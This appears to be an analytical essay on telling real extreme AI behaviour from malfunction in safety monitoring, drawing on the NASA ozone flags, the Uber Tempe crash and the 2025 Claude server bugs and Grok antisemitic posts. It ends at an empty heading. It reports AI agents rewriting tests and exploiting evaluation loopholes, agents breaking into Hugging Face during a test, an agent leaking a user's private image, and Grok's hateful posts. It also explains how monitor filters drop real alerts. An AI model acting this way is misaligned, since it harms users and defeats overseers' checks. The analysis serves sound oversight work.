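# Telling genuine extreme AI behaviour from malfunction in safety monitoring

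## What an extreme reading can mean

Safety monitoring of AI systems means recording what they write, what they do and how they score on tests, and raising an alert when something looks dangerous. The monitor, which may be a person, a program or another AI model, occasionally records an extreme reading, meaning an output, score or action far outside the usual range. Someone must then decide whether the system really behaved that way and would do so again, or whether something broke. Scientists who run measuring instruments have faced the same decision for much longer, and one of their cases is unusually well documented.

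In October 1983 a NASA satellite measured less ozone over Antarctica than anyone had reliably recorded before. NASA's software kept the readings but flagged values under 180 Dobson units (a measure of the ozone overhead) as possibly wrong. In a letter printed in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Pukelsheim, 1990), Richard McPeters of NASA's ozone team rejected the popular account that NASA missed the ozone hole because it had told its computer to ignore out-of-range readings. The Lawrence Hall of Science's *OZ6. The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85* repeats that account for school classes. The team noticed a jump in flags in mid-1984, when it processed the October 1983 data. According to *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018), the team first suspected the ageing instrument, ruled that out, and then looked for a ground measurement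 to compare. The one available, from the South Pole station, showed a normal value of about 300 units, but it was wrong because the station's staff had used the wrong wavelengths. Good data from the same station confirmed the satellite's readings in October 1984, and that December the team submitted an abstract for a conference the following August. Joseph Farman and his British colleagues announced the ozone hole from ground measurements in May 1985, three months before the conference.

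So the extreme reading was right, and the ordinary-looking one that cast doubt on it was the error.

### Four explanations

NASA's team had to decide whether its instrument was broken or the hole was real. More can go wrong with an AI system, because the machinery running the model can fail and the model is often inside a test that people have built.

The simplest case is a measurement fault, where an error in the log, sensor or grader produces a reading that does not describe what happened. For example, if a grading program counts crashed runs as passes, a model whose runs all crash will get a perfect score without solving anything.

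In a serving fault, the software or hardware that runs the model corrupts its output, and the record accurately shows what the user received. A language model produces text piece by piece, each time computing a probability for every possible next piece. If a bad update scrambles those probabilities, a sensible answer turns into nonsense that the same model would not have produced had the software and hardware been working properly.

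A set-up fault means that the test or its environment differs from what the designers believed. A network they thought was closed may be open, or the task may be impossible. For example, an AI agent (a system that acts through software tools as well as writing text) might be given a programming task whose tests no correct program can pass, and respond by rewriting the tests.

The remaining possibility is genuine behaviour, meaning that the model, running as built, did what was recorded and would tend to do it again in the same conditions, whether or not anyone intended it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the familiar example of citing non-existent precedents in legal briefs. This can happen even when the log is correct, the machines are working properly and the request is ordinary.

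Each explanation needs different evidence. An independent record of the same event can expose a measurement fault, running the same input on different machines can expose a serving fault, and inspecting the environment usually reveals a set-up fault. Large software systems nearly always contain some fault, and an investigator who looks for one will probably find it, so the investigator also needs to check whether the fault is big enough to account for the reading. For example, a grading bug that shifts a score by two points does not explain a jump of sixty.

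The explanations can also overlap, and behaviour can be real even when the test was set up badly. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often exploit loopholes in the tests meant to evaluate them. The loophole is a set-up fault, but the model still exploited it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber test in July 2026, the break-in was real, whatever was wrong with the test. A badly built test may create conditions that never arise in ordinary use. That is a good reason to doubt that the rate seen in the test will carry over, but not to remove the event from the record.

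### Did it happen, would it happen again, was it intended

People arguing over an alarming reading often confuse three claims that need different evidence. "It was a bug" may mean that the event never happened, that engineers have since fixed the cause, or that the model meant no harm.

Records can show whether an extreme behaviour happened, but testing whether it would happen again requires repeat runs. Most language models generate text partly at random, so the same request can produce different answers. If a behaviour occurs on average once in 1,000 runs, an investigator who repeats the situation 100 times has about a 90% chance of not seeing it (0.999^100 ≈ 0.905). Repeat runs that don't show the behaviour are therefore weak evidence against a rare behaviour, though they are decent evidence against a common one.

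Intention is the hardest of the three, and it only arises once the behaviour looks genuine. Bengio and colleagues' collection of documented failures includes an agent that exposed a user's private image by sending it to an outside tool. The record of the action shows where the image went, but not whether the model understood that it was private. The episode was a mistake if the model did not realise it was causing harm, and misalignment if it knew the user would object and sent the image anyway. The remedies are quite different, but the user's privacy is lost in either case, and a monitor that waits for proof of intent before raising an alert will be late in both.

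### "Malfunction" in official documents

"Malfunction" is a convenient word for measurement, serving and set-up faults collectively. Official documents use it more broadly, which can confuse readers who encounter both uses.

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They count as malfunctions both reliability problems, such as invented facts and buggy code, and loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. A system could only cause loss of control by planning well and evading oversight, so it would not be malfunctioning in the narrow sense of the word. Most of the reliability problems are genuine behaviour too.

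The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to one of several listed harms, such as a death or the serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. In its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), the European Commission explains that a malfunction is any function not performing as intended, or a failure to maintain the performance stated in the provider's technical documents. The Commission adds that the distinction between incident and malfunction is not strict. It lists examples of both together, from temporary downtime to "unexpected system behaviour". To determine causation, it asks whether the harm would have occurred without the incident or malfunction, regardless of intention.

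This breadth is sensible for companies that have to report, because they can tell the authorities about an event before working out what kind it is. But someone who later reads the filing cannot tell from the word "malfunction" which of the four explanations applies. The Act has one rule that helps to separate them: before informing the authorities, a provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A quick repair can destroy the only evidence of whether the fault lay in the machinery or in the model. These duties cover high-risk systems and are not yet in force. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* gives the start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as employment and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

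### Filters, and why monitors need them

NASA's instrument made about 50 million ozone measurements a year, and McPeters expected a small fraction to be bad because of problems such as encoding and transmission errors. No staff could check every measurement. An AI company that monitors millions of conversations or agent actions can't check them all either, so it uses filters. A filter is any rule that drops, caps, delays or downgrades a reading before it reaches the person who must decide.

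A discard removes the reading. A cap records every value above a limit as the limit, so the event still counts but its size is lost. Some filters hold a reading back until a second source confirms it, as NASA's team in effect did for some months while it looked for trustworthy ground data. Others downgrade the reading by passing it on with a lower priority or a warning label, as the 180-unit flag did. Many monitoring systems also merge repeated alerts, so that 50 alarms about the same action show up as one line on a screen. This saves a lot of reading but hides the difference between one agent that tried something once and 50 agents that all tried it.

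Regulators also filter: the European Commission says that requiring reports only for serious incidents spares authorities a flow of reports that call for no action.

Dangerous actions are rare, so even an accurate monitor can raise far more false alarms than correct alerts, which creates pressure to filter them. Suppose one agent action in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor catches 99% of the dangerous actions but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. In a million actions, it will raise 99 correct alerts and about 10,000 false alarms. Only about one alert in 100 is real, and the people who read them will soon stop expecting to find a real one. A filter that removes nine alerts in ten makes their job bearable, but its effect on safety depends on its recall, the share of correct alerts it keeps. If it removes half of the 99 correct alerts, about 50 more dangerous actions will be missed. With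 the same evidence, a stricter filter reduces false alarms but increases misses, and only better evidence can reduce both.

A filter that only flags readings can have the same effect as one that discards them if nobody checks what it flags. Farman believed that this had happened at NASA. In an oral history, quoted in a reader's comment on Gavin Schmidt's *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017), he recalled that the system was flagging something like 70% of the October data and that no one had been told. Bhartia and McPeters remember the team finding the problem within hours of processing the data and analysing it within days. Their account is better supported, because the abstract they submitted in December 1984 predates Farman's paper. However, processing ran about nine months behind the satellite, so the problem was found long after the readings were taken. Farman was still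 right to advise that a system that sets readings aside should report how many.

The 180-unit limit had a technical reason. NASA's method compared each measurement with 21 standard ozone profiles, which ranged from 200 to 650 units, and it was unreliable far outside that range. The limit reflected what the method could measure, but it was easy to mistake for the lowest level ozone could reach in the atmosphere.

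### The odds on a single reading

A small calculation shows how strongly confidence that an extreme reading is a fault depends on something the monitor may never have checked.

Suppose a monitor's readings centre on zero and one in 1,000 is faulty. Faulty readings follow a wide bell curve, with a standard deviation of 10. If the monitor gives a reading of 6, we can compare the explanations by multiplying the share of readings each accounts for by the height of its curve at 6, which measures how readily it produces a value near 6. For a fault, this gives 0.001 × 0.0333, or about 0.000033.

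If genuine readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the height of that curve at 6 is about 0.000000006. Multiplying by 0.999 hardly changes it. A fault is then about 5,500 times as likely as a genuine reading, so any sensible person would discard the reading.

Now suppose that genuine readings follow a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. This curve is also a single symmetrical hump, but it has a heavy tail, which means that very large values are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. Its height at 6 is about 0.0022, so with the same reading and fault rate, the odds become 65 to 1 that the event was genuine.

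| Genuine readings follow | Odds for a reading of 6 | Genuine readings lost per million if a filter discards everything at 6 or beyond, on either side |
|---|---|---|
| a bell curve, standard deviation 1 | 5,500 to 1 for a fault | 0.002 |
| a Student t distribution, 3 degrees of freedom | 65 to 1 for a genuine event | 9,300 |

The same filter also removes about 550 faulty readings per million in both cases. It is nearly perfect in the first case, but in the second it throws away about 17 real events for every fault.

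This t distribution is wider overall, with a standard deviation of about 1.7. Rescaling it to a standard deviation of 1 lowers the odds to 14 to 1, still in favour of a genuine event. A few thousand ordinary readings would distinguish these two curves, because they also differ in the middle, but ordinary readings can't distinguish curves that differ only beyond the ordinary range. A reading of 6 is equally likely to be genuine or a malfunction if genuine behaviour lands within half a unit of 6 about once in 30,000 readings. If a monitor discards everything above 5, analysts can collect ordinary readings for years without finding out whether genuine behaviour occurs there that often. Statistical methods for fitting the tail of a distribution extrapolate from the largest readings on record, so they also work only if the filter has kept some extreme readings.

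Counting the readings the filter removed would help show which distribution is right. With one reading in 1,000 faulty, the discard at 6 should remove about 550 readings per million if the bell curve is right and about 9,800 if the t distribution is. But analysts need to estimate the fault rate to make this comparison. If they do so by labelling every extreme reading a fault, they will get a high rate and then use it to justify the labels.

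### Twyman's law and its limit

In practice people rarely do this sum. They rely on Twyman's law, a rule of thumb named after the British media researcher Tony Twyman. Kohavi (2023), in *When Not to Trust a Published A/B Test*, gives it as "Any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong". Ronny Kohavi worked at Microsoft and Airbnb on online experiments, in which companies show two versions of a web page to randomly chosen visitors and compare the results. He writes that he invoked the law many times against extreme findings, and that in probably nine cases out of ten he and his colleagues found an issue that invalidated the result.

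Kohavi's worked example may involve no malfunction. A company changed the words on a button from "Get started" to "Watch a demo", and the share of visitors who clicked rose from 0.91% to 1.59%, a lift of 75%. About 22,000 people saw each version. Kohavi calculates that a reliable test for a lift of 5%, which he thinks is a more reasonable expectation, would need 688,000 people per version. With only 22,000, a true lift of 5% would pass the usual test of statistical significance only about 7% of the time. When it did pass, the measured lift would average 23%, because only runs that overestimate the lift by chance would pass. The clicks probably did happen, but a repeat of the test would be unlikely to show an effect that large. Anyone who selects readings because they are extreme should expect many of them to be less extreme when measured again, even if every instrument is working properly.

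The law has exceptions, hence the word "usually". The extreme results that Kohavi chose to publish had replicated several times. His figure of nine in ten also applies to web pages, where he has seen tens of thousands of experiments and knows that a lift above 10% in a key measure is extremely rare. No one has a record like that for a newly trained AI model, so no one knows how much to discount its surprising results.

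The law is also weaker when there are many readings. Gwern's *Littlewood's Law and the Global Media* cites the "law of truly large numbers": given a large enough sample, any outrageous thing is likely to happen. A behaviour that appears once in a million conversations will almost certainly not show up in a test of 1,000, but it should appear about ten times a day in a service that handles ten million daily. Each of those ten readings will look like an error to someone who sees only that one.

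Even where nine in ten extreme readings come from malfunctions, checking ten of them finds one real event on average, so the checks are worthwhile whenever missing that event would be worse than doing ten checks. That may not be true when the reading concerns the wording on a button, but it almost certainly is when an agent may be attacking someone's server.

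## Braking held back: the Uber test car in Tempe

A moving car has very little time to check an alarming reading. In early 2018, Uber's experimental self-driving cars had a filter that held back emergency braking for one second, partly so that the software could check whether the danger was real. On the evening of 18 March, one of these cars struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The filter was one of several failures. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States without assigning blame.

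### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added its own driving software, cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). A paid operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) ahead.

To predict where an object would go, the software first classified it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and that an "other" object would stay where it was. It also used an object's earlier positions, but whenever the classification changed, it discarded them and treated the object as new.

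| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | vehicle | no path predicted; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | vehicle | along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | switches several times between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and along the left lane |
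| 2.6 | 44.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | bicycle | fully in the car's path, too late to steer around; one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | bicycle | still in the car's path; delay ends, alert sounds, software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | operator turns the steering wheel |

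The woman was walking across the road from left to right, which none of these predictions included. Her successive positions would have shown this movement, but the software discarded them each time it reclassified her. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it wasn't built to expect that pedestrians might cross outside a crosswalk. It could still have projected her path from her measured speed if the classification had stayed the same.

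The car logged no sensor or system failure during the trip. The wrong predictions were therefore genuine behaviour, since the software ran as built and would probably have made similar mistakes with another pedestrian in the same place. These predictions used up 4.4 of the 5.6 seconds available, after which the software correctly registered an emergency.

### A delay and a cap

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take more braking than the software was allowed to use. The software could decelerate the car at no more than 7 metres per second squared, or about 0.71 g, although police found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. The software also could not change the deceleration faster than 5 metres per second cubed.

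In an emergency, the software did nothing for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical paper from the same investigation, the pause gave the software time to verify the hazard and calculate another path, and gave the operator time to take control. Uber said it was concerned that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. That concern is understandable, since needless hard braking can also cause a crash. Other vehicles had rear-ended Uber's cars in 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents recorded in autonomous mode over the previous 18 months, though the figures don't show how many followed sudden braking.

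If the danger remained after the one-second wait, the software checked whether braking within its limits could still prevent the collision. If so, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed. If not, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually.

This was stranger than an ordinary cap, which would have reduced any demand for harder braking to 7 metres per second squared. Uber's design did that only if the reduced braking would be enough to prevent a collision, so the car braked most gently when a collision was unavoidable. An emergency by definition meant that the car had to brake harder than the limits allowed, and avoiding an obstacle that stays put takes even harder braking a second later. Full braking could therefore follow the delay only if something had changed, such as the pedestrian stepping back or the software revising its estimate.

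The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much the delay and the limits raised the speed of impact. When the emergency began, the car was travelling at 43 mph, about 22 metres from the point of impact. Stopping from that speed takes about 27 metres of steady braking at 7 metres per second squared, so the car could not have stopped in time within its limit. But if it had braked that hard at once, it would have reached the same point at less than 20 mph, rather than 39.

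The limit on how quickly braking could build up would have prevented most of that gain. At 5 metres per second cubed, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum, so the car would still have been travelling at roughly 29 to 35 mph at impact. The lower figure counts the gentle slowing already under way for a planned right turn. When the one-second delay ended, the car was less than 4 metres away, and even instant maximum braking would have slowed it by only about 3 mph. Because the delay had left so little time to brake, the rule against braking merely to soften a collision made little difference by itself.

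Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have done much better. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, with its system braking 1.4 seconds before the original impact. In 17, the car avoided her because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed the sensors worked ideally, so its results are probably optimistic. However, when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, staged the crash on a closed course with a real XC90 and a moving dummy, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

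Uber switched off the Volvo system whenever its own software was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. These were real engineering problems, but the decision also removed a backup that could have acted while Uber's software was waiting.

### The operator who was meant to cover the gap

Uber's design relied on a human operator to brake when the software did not. Uber instructed operators to watch the road with their hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake. But the car gave no alert when the one-second delay began, so the operator had to spot the danger unaided.

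Published accounts disagree on whether and when the car alerted the driver. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the car gave the alert while it was suppressing the braking, but the NTSB's final report puts the alert at the end of that delay, 0.2 seconds before impact. ISHN's *Self-driving Uber had six seconds to avoid fatal collision* gives the NTSB's earlier findings that the emergency began 1.3 seconds before impact and that the system was not designed to alert the driver.

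The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. An inward-facing camera showed her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone, for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up again about 1 second before it. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman and braked 0.7 seconds after. An alert at the start of the delay would have given her 1.2 seconds to react, only slightly more than she had after looking up, so it would probably also have come too late.

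According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the woman and start to respond, and would likely have avoided the crash or made it less severe. So it was reasonable to think that a watchful operator could compensate when the car held back its braking, but Uber had little evidence that its operators were watchful and some that they were not. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it checked videos from the cars and caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. But spot checks remained infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash.

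About five months earlier, Uber had also gone from two operators per car to one. The second operator had sat in the passenger seat and noted unusual events on a laptop. After fitting a tablet that simplified the note-taking, Uber gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. The driver no longer had a colleague in the car who could also watch the road and might have objected to the phone.

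People tend to watch a machine less closely when it rarely fails, which researchers call automation complacency. This operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. A filter that relies on human backup can therefore become more dangerous as the rest of the system improves, because the person is less likely to be ready when the filter blocks something real.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It also found that Uber contributed by inadequately assessing safety risks, overseeing operators ineffectively, and doing too little about automation complacency. It traced all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division or formal safety plan, and its head of operations also served as safety manager despite having no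 experience in safety. The NTSB said two other factors contributed as well. The pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona did not oversee testing sufficiently.

Action suppression does not appear in the statement of probable cause. The agency accepted that a brief suppression "may be reasonable from a technical perspective", because developmental systems are expected to make errors. It objected to combining the delay with a design that withheld braking when braking could make a collision less severe but not prevent it, and it formally found that withholding braking in those cases increased the risk of testing on public roads.

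### What Uber changed, and its re-run of the crash

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. By then it had shortened the delay, tested the effect, and then removed the delay entirely. The new software could brake hard even if that would only soften a collision, and the braking could build up four times as quickly. The software also kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks.

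Uber now left Volvo's emergency braking on, because it had moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on which system should have priority. Each car carried two operators again, and a new camera system sounded a chime if the one in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds. Uber also created a separate safety department. Another developer has since acquired Uber's self-driving unit, according to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

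Uber reported no increase in hard braking from false alarms after it removed the delay. This is only weak evidence that the delay had been unnecessary. The cars ran at little more than half their former top speed on a single short loop, their software had improved in other ways, and the report came from Uber itself.

Investigators also asked Uber what difference the changes would have made in Tempe, so Uber ran the recorded sensor data through a September 2018 version of its software. According to the NTSB, Uber reported that the new version would have recognised the woman as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross the car's path. It would have started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before that impact, which would have prevented the crash.

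The re-run supports the changes to classification and path prediction, though Uber conducted it and already knew which event the software had to handle. It does not show what removing the delay achieved, because with more than 4 seconds to brake, the car could have slowed within its old limits and the old rule would not have delayed braking. A counterfactual test would have re-run the March software with only the delay switched off. By the rough estimate from the recorded speeds, the car still could not have stopped in time, even if Uber had also relaxed the limit on how quickly braking could build.

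### What companies must now report

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, first ordered companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles in 2021. The current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It applies to manufacturers and operators that the agency names, and covers prototypes and cars with a safety operator on board.

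The company must report a crash on a public road within five days of learning of it if someone is killed or taken to hospital, a pedestrian or cyclist is struck, an air bag goes off or a vehicle needs a tow. It must report less serious crashes monthly, usually if the property damage is likely to exceed $1,000. It can't wait until it has verified the facts, and must send an update if it learns more. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* described the same duties in June 2026.

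These rules apply if the automated driving system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. Under a rule that covered only the moment of impact, the Tempe crash would have counted as human driving, because the operator's hand on the wheel disengaged the software 0.02 seconds earlier.

The reports don't have to include how many miles a company's vehicles drive, so the number of crashes alone can't show which system is safer. The order also requires a report only after a crash. If software holds back emergency braking but a human brakes in time or the pedestrian gets clear, the company doesn't have to report it. The crash data therefore can't show how often a filter like Uber's blocks necessary braking.

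## Strange output from Claude and Grok in 2025: server bug or model?

Uber's car had logged no fault, so investigators could attribute its wrong predictions to its software. When a chatbot writes something bizarre, the log rarely shows whether the model or the system running it was responsible. It records the words that reached the user, which look the same whether the model rated them likely or a fault changed which words were selected. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, each investigated strange output from their chatbots and blamed a bug. Anthropic had good evidence that the system running its models was at fault. xAI had a weaker case, because nothing in its explanation suggests that the system running its chatbot, Grok, corrupted the model's output.

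### Three bugs in Claude's servers

According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), users began reporting worse answers from Claude in early August. The company began investigating late that month and found three serving faults that overlapped in time.

| Fault | Models | Dates in 2025 | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | began 5 August; fix rolled out 4 to 18 September | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour (31 August) |
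| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4; Sonnet 4 | 25 to 28 August; 25 August to 2 September | not published |
| Faulty top-k selection | Haiku 3.5 confirmed; Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 suspected | began 25 or 26 August; rollbacks on 4 September (Haiku 3.5) and 12 September (Opus 3) | not published |

In the first fault, some short requests went by mistake to servers that Anthropic was preparing for inputs of up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words). These requests got worse answers, though Anthropic doesn't explain why. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones. If a user's first message went to the wrong server, their follow-up messages probably did too. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one misdirected message during this period.

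How common the problem was also depended on where customers bought access. Misdirected requests peaked at 0.18% of the total on Amazon's Bedrock service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Two customers could therefore ask the same model the same question and give conflicting but accurate reports of how it behaved.

The corrupted output came from a wrong setting on the servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never have appeared. Someone who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and some users got obvious syntax errors in their code. A safety monitor looking for hidden messages or sabotaged code could reasonably flag either.

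In *Claude degraded quality*, the developer Simon Willison quotes an earlier Anthropic notice about Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 that fits this fault. According to the notice, an update to the software that runs the model caused Opus 4.1 to give worse or malformed answers for 56.5 hours, until 28 August. Anthropic reversed the update on Opus 4.1, but the corruption continued on Sonnet 4 until 2 September. The company seems to have fixed Opus 4.1 before it understood what was wrong with the other models.

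### How the most probable word could disappear

After the model computes a probability for each possible next token, the software discards the unlikely tokens to avoid nonsense, then picks one of the rest at random in proportion to their probabilities. Claude's software keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999.

The software therefore needs to find the most probable tokens quickly. Top-k selection picks the k tokens with the highest probabilities, such as the top 50. Exact sorting is slow because Anthropic spreads each model over tens of chips or more, so the company used an approximate version that may miss a few tokens near the bottom of the list. Missing those should hardly matter, since the software would almost never have chosen them. But a bug sometimes made the approximate version return completely wrong results that left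 out the most probable token.

Suppose a model is completing the sentence "The capital of France is" and gives "Paris" a probability of 90%, "located" 4%, and various other tokens the remaining 6%. If "Paris" drops off the list of candidates, the software has to choose among the others. Their probabilities add up to 10%, so the software multiplies each by ten to make them total 100%, which gives "located" a 40% chance. The user can't get the word the model rated highest, even though the model computed sensible probabilities.

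Anthropic had seen a similar symptom in December 2024. Its TPU software occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, when it should always choose that token. Engineers added a workaround and later traced the problem to rounding. The model computed probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but some later steps used more precise 32-bit numbers. In the 16-bit format, 0.4000 and 0.4005 round to the same value. Two steps that used different formats could therefore rank different tokens first, and the most probable token could be dropped.

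In late August 2025, Anthropic released code that fixed the rounding and removed the workaround, which it thought it no longer needed. The workaround had also been hiding the bug in approximate top-k, which now reached users. Both faults could make the most probable token disappear, so once engineers had found one explanation, they had no reason to look for another.

The top-k bug was also hard to reproduce, because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The bug appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip handles together). Its behaviour changed with the operations that ran before or after it, and even with whether debugging tools were on.

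### Why it took weeks to find them

Anthropic tests changes on benchmarks and releases them to a small group first, but its tests did not detect the problems users reported. It says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Claude also often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a bad token in the middle of a task may not change the final score.

A rough calculation suggests that a benchmark could easily have missed the first fault when it affected only 0.8% of requests. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of test questions correctly, but only 60% when requests go to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the average score falls by 0.16 percentage points. Engineers would need about a million questions for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop. At the peak, when 16% of requests were misrouted, they would need about 2,500. Even these estimates assume that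 test questions go through the same routing as users' requests. Anthropic has since promised to run quality tests continuously on the live systems to catch errors of this kind.

Privacy rules also slowed the investigation. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read conversations, particularly ones that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers could not examine many of the bad answers they needed to reproduce the bugs. The reports they had described different symptoms on different platforms and did not point to a single cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them to that day's routine change.

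The comparisons that distinguished a serving fault from a change in the model kept the model the same. Engineers reduced the top-k bug to a short piece of code that failed on TPUs and gave correct results on ordinary processors. This is the best evidence in the postmortem, because the code contains no language model, so its failure can't have come from a change in one. Neither the corruption nor the top-k bug affected Claude on Amazon's or Google's platforms. Rolling back the faulty setting ended the corruption.

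The case for a server bug is less certain for some models. On 12 September, Anthropic recorded in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that Opus 3 was affected, but in its postmortem five days later it said only that the top-k bug could have affected that model. Engineers could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 and rolled back the code there as a precaution. The one bug active in early August affected 0.8% of requests to a single model, so it only partly explains the complaints from that time. Some of those may have been the ordinary complaints that any service receives.

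### Grok's posts of 8 July

On 8 July 2025, Grok, a chatbot that answers people publicly on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Grok also made broad generalisations about people with Jewish surnames, according to The Hill's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy*. xAI deleted posts and took the chatbot offline.

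xAI published an apology and an explanation later that week. The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic racist posts* (2025) quotes its statement that an update at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July had brought back a set of outdated instructions. The update was in code "upstream" of the bot, which presumably means code that prepares what the model receives. According to The Hill, xAI said that the update was active for 16 hours and made Grok susceptible to users' posts, including extremist ones. xAI called the cause "independent of the underlying language model". It also said that it had run experiments to find the instructions responsible.

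If this account is right, a set-up fault at xAI gave the model instructions that the company did not intend. The posts were still genuine behaviour, because they were what the model tended to write under those instructions. They also look nothing like the output of Claude's broken servers. Scrambled probabilities produce stray characters and broken syntax, but Grok wrote fluent replies that suited the conversation and kept returning to the same themes.

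xAI was right that its model need not have changed. But the old instructions did not contain the posts, and a different model might have refused to follow them. The historian Angus Johnston also objected that Grok had started some of the antisemitic posting itself, without any bigoted prompt in the thread. If so, users' extremist posts cannot account for all of it. Musk himself seemed to blame the model. In a post of 12 July, which Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) quotes, he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a model. He had found "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". This was an offhand remark about how hard it was to avoid two opposite political tones, and not the result of a controlled test. Still, if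 rewriting the instructions for hours did not help, the tendency was probably at least partly in the model.

The posts came within a day of the update, which gives xAI's account some support. The fact that they stopped is weaker evidence, because taking Grok offline would have stopped them whatever the cause. A better test would give the same model the same users' posts many times, with and without the old instructions, and count the offensive replies. xAI may have done this in its experiments, but the counts matter. Suppose that removing one line cut offensive replies from 300 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. That line would be the main cause, but a bot that answered 100,000 posts a day would still write 300 offensive replies a day without it.

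### What "it was a bug" can excuse

A bug can show that a company did not intend the result. Nothing in the accounts suggests that xAI meant to restore the old instructions or that Anthropic meant to put Thai words into English answers. Finding the bug is also a reason to expect improvement, if the bug was large enough to explain what happened and the company has fixed it.

A cause outside the model does not excuse a company's weak checks. xAI's update ran for 16 hours on a bot that posts in public, and Anthropic took about a month to fix a routing error that users had been complaining about. People read Grok's posts before xAI deleted them, and programmers may have had to repair code damaged by Claude's server faults.

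Whether strange output caused by a bug is evidence about the model depends on where the bug was. Once Anthropic had repaired its servers, no prompt could reproduce the corruption, so a safety researcher can learn almost nothing about Claude from the Thai greeting. Grok's posts are evidence about Grok, because another developer could write similar instructions on purpose, or a user might find a way to insert them. The posts belong in the record of what the model will do, with the instructions that produced them. If xAI had filed them only as a software error, that record would have lost one of its most useful entries.

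### Tests that tell the causes apart

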